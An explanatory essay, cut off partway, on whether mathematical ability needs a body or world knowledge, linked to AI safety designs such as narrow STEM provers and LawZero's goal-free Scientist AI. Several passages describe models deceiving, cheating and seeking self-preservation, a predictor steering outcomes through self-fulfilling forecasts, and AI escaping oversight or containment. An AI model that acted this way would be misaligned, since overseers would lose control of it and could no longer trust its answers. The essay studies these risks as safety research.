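# Can mathematical and scientific ability be built without a body or general knowledge of the world?

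## What the question asks about bodies, knowledge and agency

People learn mathematics with a body, in a language, and against a background of ordinary knowledge about objects, events and other people. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about how much of this is necessary for mathematics. Some hold that ideas of number and space depend for their meaning on perceiving and acting with a body, which is called sensorimotor grounding. Others start from the number sense, the ability to judge quantities approximately without counting, which infants and many animals have. Still others start from language, or from formal rules alone, which a machine could follow without knowing anything else.

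The dispute has practical consequences for the design of artificial intelligence. Some safety researchers want AI systems that do mathematics or science while knowing little or nothing about people, computers or their own situation. A system with no concept of a person cannot plan to deceive one, so its ignorance would act as a safeguard. But the system must also be good at its job, so the plan can work for mathematics only if strong mathematical ability does not need general knowledge of the world. If it does, designers will have to find another way to make highly capable systems safe. The plan will probably be harder to carry out for science, because science studies the world.

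### Three things a system may lack

A body, world knowledge and agency occur together in people, and arguments about AI often treat them as one thing. World knowledge here means general knowledge of physical things, people and events, whether a system acquired it from text or some other way. Agency means choosing actions to achieve goals in an environment. A system can have world knowledge or agency without a body.

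| Example | Body | World knowledge | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Yes | Yes, from experience and from other people | Yes |
| A general language model | No | Yes, from text | Little when it only predicts text; more when developers train and run it to complete tasks |
| AlphaGeometry, a geometry prover that Google DeepMind trained on generated proofs | No | None | None beyond the search for a proof |
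| A predictor without goals, such as the proposed Scientist AI | No | Yes, possibly a great deal | None, by design |

The general language model is the row easiest to misread. The model has never seen or handled an object, but it learned from an enormous quantity of text by people who had. "Disembodied" accurately describes the machine, but some of the writers' bodily experience may have come through in the text and contributed to what the model learned.

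The geometry prover is harmless because it has no information about anything outside geometry, whereas the goal-free predictor could have a great deal of information about people and still have no goals involving them. Evidence that mathematics needs world knowledge would therefore be evidence against the possibility of an artificial mathematician that is safe because it lacks such knowledge, but would have little bearing on the goal-free predictor.

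### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text or symbol sequence. The network contains a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. Given the pieces x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next piece xₜ. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average of

−log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

over the whole text. If the model gave the true next piece a probability of 1/8, the penalty is 3; at a probability of 1/2 it is 1. The formula has no term for meaning or truth. But the text is about something, and a model predicts the end of "the glass rolled off the table and" better if its weights encode something about glasses and floors. In the same way, "the sum of the first ten odd numbers is" favours weights that encode some arithmetic.

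Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, usually on broad text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate solutions, such as worked answers to competition problems. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and the training procedure rewards those that succeed. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning well because a program can often check an answer or a proof without a human judge.

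Most mathematics models are trained in much the same way, according to *JT-Math* (2025), a paper on one such model. Developers pretrain them on large collections of mathematical and scientific text, then put them through several later stages called post-training. *Math-Models*, a public collection of small models from pre-to-post-olmo, includes versions of a one-billion-weight model trained on mathematics. For each of 15 points in its pretraining, the collection provides the model after pretraining, after a closing phase called annealing, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. Researchers can compare these versions to investigate at which stage an ability appeared.

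A model trained only on mathematical and scientific text can still learn about the world. Scientific papers describe fluids, planets and patients, and a school problem about two trains relies on the unstated facts that trains run on tracks and cannot pass through each other. A "mathematics model" may be trained from scratch, starting with random weights and no earlier pretraining, or it may be a general model that a developer continued training on mathematics. In the second case, it keeps much of what it had already learned about the world. The term "narrow model" applies only when both the training and the abilities stay within one domain.

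Transfer is a change in ability in one domain caused by training in another. It matters to the safety proposal in two ways. If training on general text improves mathematical ability, leaving that text out will make a model worse at mathematics. If training on mathematics improves other abilities, a model that starts with narrow abilities may develop broader ones.

### Formal proof and what it leaves out

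A formal proof is a list of statements in an exact notation, where every line is an axiom or a definition or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The fact that 2 + 1 = 3 has a very short one. Begin with one object, 0, and one operation, S, for "successor", which gives the next number. The numerals are abbreviations: 1 stands for S(0), 2 for S(S(0)) and 3 for S(S(S(0))). Two rules define addition:

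- a + 0 = a
- a + S(b) = S(a + b)

The proof then takes four lines.

1. 2 + 1 = 2 + S(0), because 1 stands for S(0).
2. 2 + S(0) = S(2 + 0), by the second rule, with 2 for a and 0 for b.
3. S(2 + 0) = S(2), by the first rule.
4. S(2) = S(S(S(0))) = 3, by the abbreviations.

No line of the proof relies on apples, fingers or steps along a path. Someone who had never counted anything could check it by comparing symbols, and so can a computer. A proof assistant is software that checks proofs of any length in this way, and Lean is the most important one in recent AI work. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results in the system. This is a far stricter test than asking a second language model whether an argument looks convincing.

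Lean does not check whether the definitions are the right ones. Suppose an author mistakenly wrote the second rule as a + S(b) = S(S(a + b)). Lean would then accept a proof that 2 + 1 = 4, and every step would be valid, because the plus sign would now stand for an operation that adds the second number twice. Somebody has to notice that this is not what people mean by addition. The rival accounts of mathematical ability are largely accounts of where that person's understanding of addition came from.

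Finding a proof is a different problem from checking one. The proof here took only four lines, but a hard theorem can take many thousands, with endlessly many legal moves at each line. The rules determine which moves are legal, but not which are worth making. So a computer's ability to check proofs without a body or world knowledge is no evidence that it could also find proofs, or choose theorems worth proving, without either. Testing that requires looking at systems that find proofs.

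### AI mathematics by December 2026

By the end of 2026 such systems were settling questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for generations. On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%, and that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, a rate of repair that Leech and colleagues call normal for research at this level. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples. This matters because a long blind search can sometimes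 find a counterexample, while a general proof has to cover every case by argument.

On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found together with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given point can stray from a standard estimate. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof checkers. Then OpenAI posted six papers, dated December 4, in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. As GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains, there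 is a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere under a continuous, reversible map, yet no such map between the two is smooth in both directions. (A map can be smooth in only one direction. For example, y = x³ is smooth, but its inverse, the cube root, has no finite derivative at zero.) A Lean proof establishes that at least one of these "exotic" spheres exists, and the papers extend the result to infinitely many.

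### What the companies have disclosed about training

How much these results bear on world knowledge depends on what the models had already learned, and OpenAI has disclosed little about that. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the announcement of the October release, gives the average computing effort per result, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but nothing about training data or methods. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to this a day later in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026). He wrote that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or might only be a clever use of Lean and synthetic data, with no generality outside mathematics. He also complained that nobody knew the failure rate. The figure of 372 out of about 4,000 largely answers that complaint, but his objection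 about training remains unanswered.

The clearest disclosure concerns an earlier OpenAI model, which in May 2026 disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* attributes the proof to a general-purpose reasoning model, not to a system trained specifically for mathematics or equipped to search through proof strategies. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also describes a large language model trained for general reasoning. Such a model almost certainly had broad pretraining, which would have given it a great deal of world knowledge. It may still have had extensive mathematical training, and the October model may not have been of the same kind.

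OpenAI's announcement links to the company's September page, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), for a description of the October model. The page presents a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The work was clearly done by agents, which are models running as programs that choose their own next steps. They reached the solution about 88 hours after the first was launched, according to the company's account, which Willison (2026) quotes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. Willison also quotes Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who was working on related problems with Alpöge. Buckmaster had put drafts of that work into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and asked whether the model had access to them or had trained on them. He says OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data but did not answer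 the question about training.

The Riemann proof is a mixed case for another reason. Alpöge steered the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Alpöge had a body and a lifetime's knowledge of the world. Claude very likely had plenty of world knowledge too, since Claude models are general products that people use for conversation and programming as well as mathematics.

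The October and December results show that a machine can do research mathematics without a body of its own, whatever the models read in training. They do not show whether it needs world knowledge or agency, because no one has shown that the models lacked either, and a system can succeed while having something it does not need. To find out whether world knowledge is necessary, an experimenter would have to compare systems that differ in world knowledge and in as little else as possible.

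The contribution of inherited text is even harder to isolate. No one has seen a four-dimensional sphere, so GeekRadar explains it by starting with an ordinary spherical surface, where a person confined to a tiny patch needs two coordinates to give a position, and then raising the number of coordinates to four. Mathematical writing is full of such explanations, and a language model with broad pretraining has been trained on a vast number of them. They may convey something from the writers' experience of space that helps the model find proofs, or they may be aids for human readers that a system working on symbols doesn't need. The record of solved problems doesn't show which is true.

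## The case for narrow or non-agentic AI mathematicians and scientists

Text written by people contains information about people, whether or not it improves a model's mathematics. Some safety researchers would therefore leave most of it out of training and settle for a machine that knows little beyond mathematics or abstract science. Others would keep the text and try to build a machine with no goals. Both groups worry about a capable system that pursues its own goals and understands people well enough to deceive them. None of the proposed systems has a body, but nobody relies on that for safety, because a program can send messages and run code without one.

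### Leaving out knowledge of people

A common approach to safe AI is to have a system learn what people value from their words, choices and approval. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant ask researchers to also put more effort into designs that work without any model of human beings. Detailed knowledge of what people believe and want is much of what a system would need to manipulate them, so a system that has never learned about people is a long way from being able to do so, even if something has gone wrong with its goals.

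Keeping a system ignorant of people makes some kinds of supervision harder, though. If people inspect the system's reasoning during training and correct it, the system will probably learn about its inspectors to satisfy them. A designer who wants the system to have no model of people has to give up this oversight, which might have prevented more harm than the ignorance does.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a training plan of this kind, called STEM AI. Developers train a model only on problems in abstract science, engineering or mathematics. They also use transparency tools, which inspect a network's internal computations, to check that these computations involve nothing outside those problems. The plan withholds knowledge of the world, especially of people, but a STEM AI could still be an agent with goals, in an environment consisting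 entirely of equations.

Hubinger doubts that keeping a model ignorant of the world is enough to make it safe. If training could continue to perfection, it would probably produce a problem-solver whose aims conflict with human interests, since extra resources help with almost any problem. The hope is that real training stops short of this, because a model that never considers the outside world cannot plan to take resources from it. Leaving people out of the training data may also help, since a model that learns to simulate agents is more likely to become one.

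Even so, a model that deals only with the problems it is given could design a second model that deals with other things. For example, if a user asks for a way to predict electricity demand, the answer might be a learning program. Once somebody runs that program on real data, it can learn about the people who use the electricity. Hubinger sees two remedies. Developers could rule out any optimization inside the trained model, meaning any search among options for the one that best meets some goal. Or they could allow only myopic optimization, which concerns the immediate task and ignores later consequences. Hubinger hopes that either rule would be easier to enforce in a model that contains no representation of people.

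### What a prover could learn from pure mathematics

Training only on pure mathematics is the extreme case of restricting an AI's training data. The axioms of arithmetic do not imply any facts about the physical world. The two rules for addition yield infinitely many theorems, all of them about numbers. The axioms of set theory cover a far larger range of objects, but none of the theorems are about people or processors. The argument is that a prover trained from scratch on pure mathematics alone could therefore become extremely good at it without being able to work out that it is running in a physical world.

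The logical point is correct, but it offers limited protection because a prover's training data can contain evidence about our world. Arithmetic can encode any computer program, including simulations of any world that a computer could simulate, people included. Nothing in the axioms identifies which of these worlds is real, so a prover with only the axioms would have no reason to favour Earth. But a list of theorems that human mathematicians chose, in their own order and notation, is evidence about the people who chose them. Computer code contains more evidence of this kind, because programmers name variables after customers, dates and screens. A developer who wanted to teach the prover programming without giving it this evidence would have to strip such names out.

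A small leak of information about the world could also reveal more than its size suggests. The laws of physics take very few bits to state, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out in a different context, so a fairly small number of well-chosen experiments could in principle identify them. A prover cannot choose experiments on the physical world, so it would find the laws much harder to identify than a physicist would. Still, it is safer to say that a clean training set contains no direct information about the world than to say it contains none at all.

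*Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI*, a short online proposal, would almost entirely avoid having people choose theorems. A person enters definitions but no proofs. The definition of a gradient refers to limits, the definition of a limit refers to real numbers, and so on down to ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The training procedure generates random well-formed statements, and the model learns by trying to prove or disprove them. MINIMO, a small prover that learns from conjectures it generates itself, works in a broadly similar way. The definitions still come from people, but they contain very little information about human psychology or the machine's hardware. Guessing who is asking a question, or why, would also give the model almost no advantage in training.

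Sceptics reply that the prover still runs on a physical computer, which developers log in to and measure. Nobody knows how to make a computer system fully secure against human attackers, let alone against something more capable. Containment therefore depends partly on what the prover knows and how capable it is, so safety is a matter of degree. A prover slightly better than the best human mathematicians plausibly has a wide margin of safety if it is ignorant of the world, but it is unclear how wide that margin would be for a prover of unlimited power.

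### Whether a proof-only system would be useful

Defenders of such a prover often concede that they do not know how it would make the world safer. Hubinger is more hopeful about the economic value of a STEM AI, since purely technical advances such as predicting how proteins fold could help cure major diseases. But proteins are physical things, so this value comes from the science in the training data. Removing that science makes the system safer but also takes away many of its best uses.

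Researchers hope that early advanced AI systems will help them align later ones, meaning make them do what people intend. A STEM AI is safe because it does not think about people, so Hubinger concludes that it cannot do work that is about people, including alignment. It might even do harm by speeding up technology in general, which would make dangerous AI easier to build but no easier to align.

*Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI* gives a partial answer. Computer programs are mathematical objects, so once someone has defined how programs behave, "Will program X do Y?" is an ordinary question for a prover. Researchers would give the system a toy problem and ask for short programs that solve it and about which many short theorems hold. Most of the output would be trivial at first, so they would discard theorems that are true of every trivial program, and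 theorems that a copy of the model with a tenth of the weights could also prove. The hope is that interesting designs for AI systems would remain. People would read the designs and theorems but must not run the programs, because the ignorance that made the prover safe may not carry over to a program it generates. This is Hubinger's problem of the second model again, and the proposal relies on people having the discipline not to run the programs.

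Theorems about programs would help with alignment only if someone translated the goals of alignment into formal statements, which nobody has done. A researcher wants an AI system that is "trying to help me", and it is unclear what theorem would express that. An optimist could argue that general results about which programs achieve their goals, in environments that contain other programs, would eventually cover this case, but someone would still have to define helping formally. A prover with no knowledge of people could not notice if that definition were wrong, just as Lean would accept a proof that 2 + 1 = 4 if an author had defined addition wrongly.

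People also have to understand what the prover finds. An answer of "true" or "false" would settle a conjecture but teach mathematicians little, and a complete formal proof can be too long for anyone to read. Explaining a proof well requires knowledge about people, including what readers already know and what they find difficult. Developers could have a separate language model with broad knowledge write the explanations. The proof checker would still guarantee the theorem, but the combined system would now have knowledge of the world, and each added channel between the prover and its users would give them another way to influence each other.

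In 2020, Hubinger left open whether machine learning would handle hard scientific problems as well as it handled language. The mathematical results of 2026 show that it can, but the clearest disclosure about training concerns a general-purpose model. It is still uncertain whether a model trained on restricted data could match a general-purpose one. If it could not, companies would have little commercial reason to build it.

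### Scientist AI: knowledge without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop non-agentic AI. His reason, given in *Introducing LawZero*, was evidence that leading models already deceive, cheat and try to preserve themselves. LawZero's design is called Scientist AI, after an idealized theorist who wants to understand the world but has no preference about what happens in it.

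*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* divides agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence includes both knowledge and reasoning. Affordances are the actions a system can take, for example through a body or an internet connection. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning. A network that estimates how likely a photograph is to show a cat has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers give mistakes about cats twice the weight. A language model that only predicts human text is not goal-directed in this sense, although it can imitate people who are. Later training to please users usually adds goals.

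According to the paper, a system needs intelligence, affordances and goals to be dangerous in the relevant way, so removing any one of them would remove most of the risk. A narrow system has limited intelligence, whereas Scientist AI is meant to have as much intelligence as possible but few affordances and no goals. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say in *The Scientist AI*, a LawZero white paper, that Scientist AI needs knowledge at many levels of abstraction, much of which exists only in humanity's accumulated writing. Evidence against training on mathematics alone would therefore count against STEM AI but not against Scientist AI.

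The system generates theories that could explain its data and weighs them by Bayes' rule. For a theory T whose statement takes ℓ bits,

P(T | data) ∝ P(data | T) × 2^(−ℓ).

The first factor favours theories that fit the data, and the second favours short ones. If two theories fit equally well but one is ten bits longer, the longer one gets 1/1,024 as much weight. The system answers a question by taking a weighted average of all the theories' answers. Suppose one theory has a weight of 0.7 and gives a 1% chance that an action causes harm, while its only rival has a weight of 0.3 and gives a 40% chance. The average is 12.7%. A system that used only the likelier theory would report 1%, and a user might take the action as a result.

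No computer can calculate exact averages over all possible theories, so a neural network has to approximate them. This approach should need less real data, because stating how the world works takes much less information than answering every question about it. Once the system has good theories, it can also generate its own practice questions from them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that researchers have tried the necessary methods only on small, specialised theories, and that nobody has yet shown they work at the scale of leading models.

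### How the training data separate claims from facts

An ordinary language model learns from "the Earth is flat" to continue texts in that way. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want the system to learn from the same sentence that somebody wrote it. They call the conversion contextualization. Take a blog post from 2025 that says a certain conjecture is true:

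1. A program rewrites the post as a record of a communication: this author claimed, on this site, in 2025, that the conjecture is true. The record is correct even if the conjecture is false. The program reserves plain factual form for direct measurements, the results of computations and proved statements, so a machine-checked proof would count as a fact.
2. The training procedure adds a hidden variable, "the conjecture is true", that no record in the data has to settle. The network must give it a probability and use it to help explain why the author made the claim. Other mathematicians' claims and any failed attempts at a proof bear on the same variable.
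3. Training adjusts the network, called the predictor, towards the Bayesian probability of each statement given the fixed dataset. Its answer to a question is a probability and nothing else.
4. A second network, the explainer, can propose intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch. The predictor judges each of them, and the judgements improve its estimate for the conjecture.
5. Ordinary software around the predictor, called the scaffold, decides what to release. It asks the predictor how much releasing the answer would raise the probability of some specified harm. If the increase is too large, it withholds the answer.

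The same treatment applies to sentences that cannot be true or false. "Hello!" becomes a record that someone said "Hello!", so the predictor learns about greetings without learning to greet. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that if flat-Earth texts became very common online, the predictor would learn more about the people who write them but would not necessarily change its estimate of the Earth's shape.

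Mathematics suits this scheme unusually well, because computers can produce any number of proved statements in factual form. In history or politics, almost every statement is someone's claim, and the predictor has to infer the facts indirectly. Bengio and colleagues assume that it will, because one fact can explain thousands of separate claims and is therefore the simpler explanation. They leave this assumption for experiments to test, and they specify what the rewriting program must achieve but don't provide a finished one. They also argue that rewriting removes no information, so the predictor could in principle recover an ordinary language model's predictions. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the approach requires changes only to the training objective and how the data is processed. That would limit the cost of adopting it, but the predictor has to be trained from random weights,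 because an existing language model would carry over the human drives it had learned to imitate.

### Why the predictor should have no stake in its answers

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If a respected system predicts that a price will fall, people may sell and push the price down. Training that rewarded a predictor whenever its published forecasts came true could teach it to publish self-fulfilling ones. Bengio and colleagues therefore require consequence invariance, which means that training must never favour one predictor over another because of what happens after people use its answers. The predictor may still estimate the effects of its own answers.

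They illustrate the requirement with a counter that moves one step left or right at each tick. The predictor publishes a probability of a step to the right, and if that probability is between 1/4 and 3/4, the counter moves right with exactly that probability. Every forecast in this range is therefore accurate, and a predictor with a hidden aim could choose among them to steer the counter towards a number such as +5. A consequence-invariant predictor cannot do this, because left and right are mirror images here. Its forecast of a step right at 3 must equal its forecast of a step left at −3, and a rule that pulls the counter towards +5 from both sides violates that condition. A rule that pulls the counter towards 0 can satisfy it, so the invariance doesn't prevent that kind of steering, as they acknowledge. The real world may also contain few symmetries this neat.

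### What the safety theorem assumes

No real training run would reach the ideal predictor, and the remaining errors might happen to add up to something dangerous. The central theorem of the 2026 paper limits the probability of that. The designers first choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if its use, with the scaffold's safety check in place, raises the odds of that event by more than a set amount compared with releasing no answers at all. Now sort all possible predictors into bands according to how well they score on the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can raise the share within a band. At every step of training,

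probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R.

The dangerous share within each band is at most C × R, so the average over the bands is also at most C × R. To use invented figures, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training can make dangerous predictors at most a thousand times as common, the risk is at most one in a million.

The argument then depends on R and C being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine the predictor as a safety check on a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, with 100 critical moments for each. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000). They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. Independence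 is still the weak point of the intuition, because a network's errors often have a common cause. If a network wrongly treats a certain kind of flattery as harmless, for instance, that one mistake could produce all 10,000 errors. Similarly, they acknowledge in the paper's appendix that dangerous predictors may be much more common if the errors that matter for harm hardly affect the training score.

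The argument that C is small depends on consequence invariance. If training contains no signal about consequences, it does not directly select for dangerous predictors and could favour them only by accident. The safety case also assumes that the dataset and the initial weighting of theories do not favour any outcome, and that the ideal predictor is itself safe enough with the scaffold's check in place.

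Nobody can calculate R or C in practice. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores, but finding none would not prove the claim. Sampling is especially hard among highly accurate predictors, where it matters most, because a network with random weights is almost never that accurate. The theorem identifies which quantities would have to be small, so experimenters know what to look for, but it does not yet show that a system built this way would be safe.

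The network may also represent more than it reports. Bengio accepts this possibility in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* and claims only that the system's confident answers would be trustworthy. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) makes clear that the theorem does not cover deliberate misuse or isolated honest mistakes.

### Building an agent around a predictor

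A user could turn a goal-free predictor into an agent with a simple program that repeatedly queries it for what someone pursuing a given goal would do next, carries out the answer and adds the result to the next query. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes this risk, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that the complete system may be agentic even if the predictor is not. Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public ask only questions of fact, refuse questions about how an agent would behave, and use another copy of the system to screen for harm.

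LawZero also intends to build agents of this kind itself, with the predictor as a check on them. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes to install a software patch. The scaffold supplies the goal and the plan, and the predictor forecasts what the patch would do. People can read the goals in the scaffold's code, whereas an ordinary agent's goals may be hidden in its weights. But the theorem does not cover such systems, and Bengio and colleagues leave their safety to later work. There will be strong demand for these systems. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) agrees that a system could in theory be highly capable without being an agent, but points to the economic pressure to take people out of the loop. A developer that built only goal-free predictors would also have to keep up with rivals that are spending enormous sums and improving their systems quickly.

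The absence of goals also limits what an AI can do in science. The system Fornasiere and colleagues describe runs no experiments and has no goal that would lead it to. If two theories explain all past observations equally well, it averages their predictions and does not test which theory is right. Its predictions can still help people choose an experiment by showing where the theories disagree. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that this would make agents trained by reinforcement learning unnecessary for designing experiments. Someone else would still have to run them. Mathematics depends much less on new observations, so this limitation matters less there, at least until the system has to choose what to prove.

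### Whether the search for a proof is a form of agency

Finding a proof may require goals, even though checking one does not. People began with no mathematics. They noticed patterns, turned some of them into definitions and rules, and used those to look for more. There are too many possible patterns and analogies to try them all, so mathematicians have to learn from small signs of success which ones are promising. On this view, discovery needs learned exploration, and the usual way to train that is reinforcement learning. A model that only imitated existing proofs would learn good steps without learning to think ahead.

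Simple rules can be hard to use well. The nine rules of Go fit on a page of code, but no computer can calculate perfect play. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, surpassed human players with the help of games generated from the rules. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites this result to argue for learning from generated data, and it is encouraging for a prover that starts from axioms. But a program that prefers winning to losing is goal-directed by the paper's own definition, and so is a prover trained with rewards for finished proofs.

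Proof search can therefore count as a very confined kind of agency. The prover's environment is a list of statements still to prove, and its actions are legal proof steps. None of these steps can obtain more computers, and the prover has no information with which to plan to get them. The paper treats such narrow agents as a separate option that might be safe if their abilities and permitted actions were limited enough. Much of the safety of a prover trained by reward therefore comes from its ignorance of the world. If strong mathematics turned out to require both reward-driven search and broad knowledge of the world, an AI mathematician would have both goals and an understanding of people, and neither proposal, as it stands, would work for mathematics.

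The search may not have to be trained by reward. A model could break a problem into smaller conjectures, solve the ones that resemble known mathematics and learn from each new theorem. AlphaGeometry's language model learned to predict steps in generated proofs, while a conventional program did much of the searching. Similarly, in Scientist AI, the explainer proposes arguments and the neutral predictor judges them. Bengio and colleagues would let a learned component choose database searches or calculations, provided that its training defines success as better prediction and never as an effect on the world.

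Hubinger identifies a problem with this division while discussing Microscope AI, a related proposal in which people study the inside of a predictive model and make all the decisions themselves. A model that can determine which action would be best for an agent probably has to search for it internally. The same would apply to a predictor that can determine which lemma a good mathematician should try next. The component that was supposed to do no optimization may then do some internally, even if it never selects an action in the world. The successes of 2026 do not settle whether a system without goals could find hard proofs.

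### The claims that evidence can test

The proposals depend on different empirical claims, and some of the evidence that would sink one of them would leave another untouched.

| Claim | Proposal that needs it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on mathematics alone can produce a strong mathematician | STEM AI for mathematics; pure provers | General text keeps improving mathematical ability when other conditions are equal |
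| Advanced mathematics needs neither a body nor other people's descriptions of bodily experience | Pure provers | People or models that lack such experience also lack particular mathematical abilities |
| A model trained on mathematics stays narrow | STEM AI; pure provers | Mathematical training improves unrelated abilities, or filtered data still reveal facts about people |
| Useful science needs little knowledge of people and everyday life | STEM AI for science | Discovery systems fail without such knowledge |
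| A predictor can learn what is true from records of what people claim | Scientist AI | Its factual answers repeat popular errors |
| Dangerous predictors are rare among equally accurate ones | Scientist AI | Testers find many of them with similar training scores |
| Strong proof search does not require goals that extend beyond the proof | All of them, when they do mathematics | Only systems with broader goals find hard proofs |

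## Four accounts of where mathematical ability comes from

Anyone who builds a prover from axioms alone is assuming that mathematical ability needs only rules, and not a body, inborn systems or a language. Claims about these sources differ in strength. For example, counting on fingers may simply help people learn arithmetic, or it may be necessary for them, so that a child who could not use any fingers would never learn. The strongest claim is that any learner, including a machine, needs something like it. Only a claim this strong would rule out a machine mathematician without a body, but nearly all the psychological evidence comes from people.

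### Learning from actions

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that knowledge begins in action. During what he called the sensorimotor stage, from birth to about age two, a baby knows things by what it can do with them, such as sucking, grasping or pushing. Piaget liked to tell a story about a mathematician friend who, as a small boy, counted a row of pebbles from left to right and got ten. He counted from right to left and got ten again, then put the pebbles in a circle and still got ten. He had discovered that a total does not depend on the order of counting. Piaget thought the boy had learned something about his own actions rather than about the pebbles, because he had put them in order himself. On this view, children later carry out such actions in imagination, and eventually on symbols.

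The linguist George Lakoff and the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez give a more detailed theory in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000). They accept that people are born able to recognise very small numbers of things, and ask how people get from there to college mathematics. They argue in the chapter *A Brief Introduction to the Cognitive Science of the Embodied Mind* that people do it by reusing the mental abilities of everyday life. For example, if a coin is in a purse and the purse is in a bag, everyone can see that the coin is in the bag. Lakoff and Núñez say that people understand mathematical classes as containers, and so find it just as obvious that a member of a class belongs to any larger class around it.

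Their main tool is the conceptual metaphor, which maps a familiar domain onto an abstract one. Lakoff explains in a short statement on Edge, a website for essays by scientists, that such metaphors preserve patterns of inference. Whatever follows about the familiar things therefore also follows about the abstract ones, which is how a small inborn ability could grow into arithmetic. In the metaphor of arithmetic as object collection, the mapping is:

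| Collecting objects | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| A collection of a certain size | A number |
| A bigger collection | A greater number |
| Putting two collections together | Addition |
| Taking a smaller collection out of a larger one | Subtraction |

Pushing three pebbles towards two makes the same pile as pushing two towards three, so 3 + 2 = 2 + 3. This doesn't depend on the sizes of the piles, so the metaphor gives the commutative law of addition, a + b = b + a, for any two collections.

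The metaphor has trouble with zero and negative numbers. Taking two pebbles from two leaves no collection, and nobody can take five from three. Lakoff and Núñez concede, in an earlier text quoted in *Embodying Arithmetic* (Lawler and Breck, 1998), that zero here is only the absence of a collection, and that negative numbers and fractions do not arise. A second metaphor has to supply them, in which numbers are places on a path, and adding and subtracting are walking in opposite directions. Zero is then a place like any other, and a person who starts at 3 and walks back five steps arrives at −2.

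Lakoff and Núñez argue that people understand even complex arithmetic, which includes "imaginary" numbers, through the everyday idea of rotation. Multiplying by −1 takes 3 to −3, which is a half-turn around zero. Two quarter-turns make a half-turn, so a quarter-turn acts like multiplying by an imaginary number whose square is −1.

Winter and Yoshimi (2020), in *Metaphor and the Philosophical Implications of Embodied Mathematics*, describe the theory's four "grounding" metaphors, which connect arithmetic to experience: collecting objects, building objects from parts, using a measuring stick and moving along a path. "Linking" metaphors connect one branch of mathematics to another. Even infinity has a bodily source in the theory. People know what it is like to finish a repeated task, such as carrying all the boxes out of a room, and they imagine a similar final state for a process that never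 ends.

Lakoff and Núñez also draw on a model of motor control by Srini Narayanan, a computer scientist. The model controls an action in stages, such as getting ready, starting, repeating and finishing. When its signals do not reach the muscles, the same system can draw inferences about events. This suggests that circuits for movement could also do some abstract reasoning. But Narayanan's system was a computer simulation, so it is evidence that a machine could have the useful structure of motor control without a body.

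### Whether mathematics needs the metaphors

Winter and Yoshimi distinguish two claims that writers about metaphor often confuse. A metaphor is conducive to an idea if it makes the idea easier to learn or use, and constitutive of the idea if nobody could have the idea without it. Lakoff and Núñez make the stronger claim about mathematics, but Winter and Yoshimi find that the evidence supports only the weaker one.

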